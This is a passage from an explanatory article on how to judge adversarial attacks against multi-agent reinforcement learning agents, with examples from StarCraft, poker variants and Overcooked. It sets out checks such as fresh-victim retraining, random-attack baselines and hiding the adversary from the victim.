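| Condition | Ordinary team | Best of seven other methods | Interaction-breaking training |
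|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.8% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| Random disturbances | 83.0% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| Wolfpack attack, which strikes one marine and then selected teammates | 14.6% | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| Interaction-breaking attack | 7.3% | 15.6% | 88.4% |
| One marine missing | 13.3% | 25.4% | 87.0% |

The fourth row favours the new method, because only its teams had trained against that attack. The last row is better evidence, since none of the methods trained teams with a marine missing. With two units missing, no method could win on this map or on three other small ones, so those scores of zero can't be used to compare the teams.

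Surviving real sabotage doesn't prove that a team is safe either. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026), a team chooses a joint plan, and hidden hostile members can then replace their own parts of it. The team sees the plan and the reward but not what each member did.

Suppose plans A and B both earn a reward of 1 when everyone follows them. The hostile member may be able to ruin A but not B, or B but not A. If that member never interferes, the team earns 1 every time and can't find out which plan is safe. Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can avoid this kind of problem. They show that a team's total shortfall against the worst possible attack is the sum of its shortfall against the attacks that occurred and the further harm the attacker could have done but didn't. The team can't measure that further harm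 from its own experience.

### Limits on the size or frequency of attacks

Many researchers allow sabotage but limit how strong or frequent it can be. An early example is *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Pinto and colleagues trained an adversary to push the victim with forces of limited strength.

The three-column game shows why a limit can help. Suppose the adversary may play the bad column, E, in at most a share $\kappa$ of rounds. It will use the whole allowance and otherwise play whichever of C and D hurts more. A victim that plays A with probability $p$ then earns

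$$(1-\kappa)\min(p,\,1-p)-\kappa.$$

The victim still does best by playing each row half the time, which earns it $0.5-1.5\kappa$, or 0.35 when $\kappa$ is 0.1. The adversary sabotages the game whenever it can, but the victim learns to prepare for both C and D from the other rounds. If $\kappa$ is 1, the victim's choice makes no difference.

The limit is difficult to choose because a low one can exclude real threats and a high one brings back the original problem, as happened with the hopping robot. The size of an action is also a poor guide to its harm, since a cook can block the dispenser by taking one step.

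An adversary may even learn to exploit how a program measures the limit. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) trains an adversary that changes how the environment responds to the victim, while a penalty keeps those changes small. If the program measures the changes only in situations that the adversary produces, the adversary may learn to produce situations in which the changes look small. To prevent this, the paper measures them in randomly chosen situations.

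A guarantee that holds only under limited interference may not cover a real attacker. Sun and Wang make this point about hidden teammates, which can interfere at every step.

### Training a fresh victim

A developer can test whether a victim could learn to do better against an attack by freezing the adversary and training a new victim against it from scratch. If the new victim does much better than the original, the original had a weakness. Against column E, a new victim would still earn −1, so losing to it doesn't reveal a weakness.

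A new victim's failure is less informative than its success, because the victim may have trained badly. A success can also be too narrow to be useful, as with the retrained runner that forgot how to deal with a normal blocker, so the developer should also test the new victim with ordinary partners or opponents.

### Comparing the attack with unskilled ones

A learned attack should do more damage than an opponent that does nothing or moves at random. The fallen blocker in You Shall Not Pass met this standard easily, but the results in Kick and Defend were less clear.

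The unskilled attack also needs to be as large as the skilled one. In the StarCraft table, the ordinary team won 83.0% of battles under random disturbances and 7.3% under the interaction-breaking attack. But the random disturbances affected one marine at a time, with a little noise and a 30% chance of a forced action. The interaction-breaking attack could affect the whole team's view and the actions of up to four marines, so the comparison doesn't show how much the careful choice of targets mattered.

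*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) makes a closer comparison in Leduc, a small poker game with six cards and three possible actions. The adversary can remove one of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. Without interference, the victim won an average of 0.05 per hand. When the adversary learned which actions to remove, the victim lost an average of 2.32. When a program removed actions at random in the same number of situations, about 65, the victim lost 1.03. The adversary's choice of targets therefore accounts for more than half of the damage.

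This control matched the number of situations but not how often they arose. In a separate check, the learned attack affected 66% of the victim's decisions and a random one affected 76%, so the learned attack probably didn't gain its advantage by interfering more often.

The result also depends on the size of the attack. Kuhn poker, a simpler game, has six situations in which the victim must choose between two actions. When the attacks covered four of them, random removal did more harm than learned removal, with a loss of 0.41 compared with 0.28. When they covered all six, the victim had no choices left, and the losses were similar, at 0.92 for random removal and 0.98 for learned removal.

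Even a clear advantage over random removal doesn't prove that the victim has a weakness. When Kujur trained a new Leduc player from scratch under the frozen attack, the new player lost 2.71 per hand. The adversary seems to have found the decisions that matter most in Leduc, where losing options would hurt any player.

However, a normally trained player that had not seen the attack before testing lost only 0.58. The new player probably did worse because its opponent was also training and learned to exploit a player with fewer options. A cleaner test would have kept the opponent fixed.

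The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. Its scores also vary with the set-up, so the comparison within one experiment is more reliable than any single score. Another of its experiments with the same game and learning algorithm gives a loss of 3.50 under learned removal.

### Trying the attack on other victims

A developer can't use an attack to tell which victim is better if it reduces every victim to the same minimum score, as the plain attack of Lauffer and colleagues did in STORM. If some victims do well against an adversary, the developer at least knows that the adversary hasn't made the task impossible.

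Equal scores across victims don't always mean sabotage, because the victims may share a weakness, as the different Go programs did when Tseng and colleagues attacked them. Different scores can also mislead, because a cook who can manage alone will do better with any bad partner than one who can't.

Reusing one adversary shows whether the same behaviour harms other victims, while an adversary trained for each victim can learn to exploit that victim's own weaknesses. In Kuhn poker, Kujur found that new players lost 1.03 per hand to an attack learned against one player, compared with 0.87 to attacks trained against each player separately. One would expect this if the attack exploits the game more than the individual player.

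### Checking what the adversary gives up

In a common-payoff game, the adversary and the fresh victim receive the same score. If that score is high, the adversary can be a useful partner to at least one agent. The developer can then freeze the fresh victim and train a replacement for the adversary. If the replacement earns much more, the adversary was giving up reward when it played with the fresh victim.

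In the earlier game, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others give at most 0.9. This check would catch an adversary that plays one of those two. A fresh victim would learn to match it and get 0.9, but a replacement would switch to the action that gives 1.

The check can be too strict, since the adversary might still be a best response to some other partner. It can also flag a slow cook, whom the victim may well meet in practice. The adversary's own results are easier to interpret in games where the players have separate rewards. Wachi's table, for instance, shows how often both the adversarial driver and the tested car failed. The adversary's losses don't matter if the threat is a hacked robot.

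### Changing what the victim sees

A developer can look for the cause of a failure by hiding the adversary from the victim and leaving everything else the same. If the victim improves, as the blinded runner did, its reaction to seeing the adversary caused the failure. Gleave and colleagues contrast such a victim with an ideal Bayesian agent, which would never do worse with extra information.

If hiding the adversary from the victim doesn't improve the victim's performance, the adversary may be physically in the way. But hiding it can also create a new problem while removing the original one, because the victim may need to see its partner to cooperate. The values that replace the hidden observations can also hurt performance if the victim never encountered anything like them in training.

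Examining the victim's network activity is less conclusive. Gleave and colleagues modelled this activity during games with one normal opponent, then measured how unusual it was in other games. Their adversaries produced very unusual activity. But in Sumo with humanoid robots, two other normal opponents produced activity as unusual as a randomly moving opponent did. Unusual activity can therefore indicate an unfamiliar opponent, even when the victim plays well.

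### Asking whether it could happen in use

An attack may reveal a real weakness that nobody could exploit outside the simulator, so the developer needs to check what a real attacker could do and know. Kujur's Leduc adversary could see the victim's private card, which a real attacker might not be able to see. When the adversary had only public information, the victim's loss fell from 2.30 to 1.71 per hand, still well above the 0.98 from random removal.

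It also matters when the adversary gains that knowledge. Sun and Wang show that if a hostile teammate sees the team's plan before acting, the team can do as well with a fixed plan for each situation as with a random one. If the teammate must act without seeing it, the team may need to choose at random to stay unpredictable.

Recordings of people can show that a behaviour is realistic, but a behaviour missing from them may still be realistic. Nobody would have found the cyclic attack in ordinary games of Go, yet a person learned it from the adversary and won with it. As with simulated crashes, the victim must also have been able to avoid the failure before a developer can blame the victim for it.

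### A fall from 240 points to zero

A cook in Overcooked might score 240 points with a copy of itself and 0 with an adversary. Two different adversaries could cause the 0. The first stands in front of the plate dispenser, and the second always walks anticlockwise around the kitchen. The results below are invented.

| Check | Adversary at the dispenser | Anticlockwise adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh victim with the frozen adversary | 0 | 220 |
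| Original victim with a partner that stands still in a random place | 130 | 130 |
| Original victim with a partner that moves as much as the adversary, but at random | 130 | 100 |
| Five other victims with the adversary | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 20, 140, 200, 230 |
| Fresh victim with a trained replacement for the adversary | 120 | 225 |
| Original victim when it can't see the adversary | 0 | 90 |
| Behaviour in recordings of people | Never | In one game in six |

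The anticlockwise adversary has found a weakness. A fresh victim scores 220 with it, and a replacement would add only 5 points, so the adversary gives up very little. Random movement does less damage, and some other victims cope well. The original victim partly recovers when it can't see the adversary, so its reactions to the adversary are at least part of the problem. Because people also walk anticlockwise, the developer should train the cook with anticlockwise partners and then check that it still works well with clockwise ones.

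The adversary at the dispenser also does more damage than its random counterparts, but only because it stands still in the one place where doing so stops all service. Every victim scores zero with it, and the fresh victim would gain 120 points if the adversary were replaced. The developer can discard this attack if every real partner wants to serve soup. But if a robot could break down in front of the plates, the zero score shows a weakness in the kitchen's layout, and a second dispenser would help more than further training.
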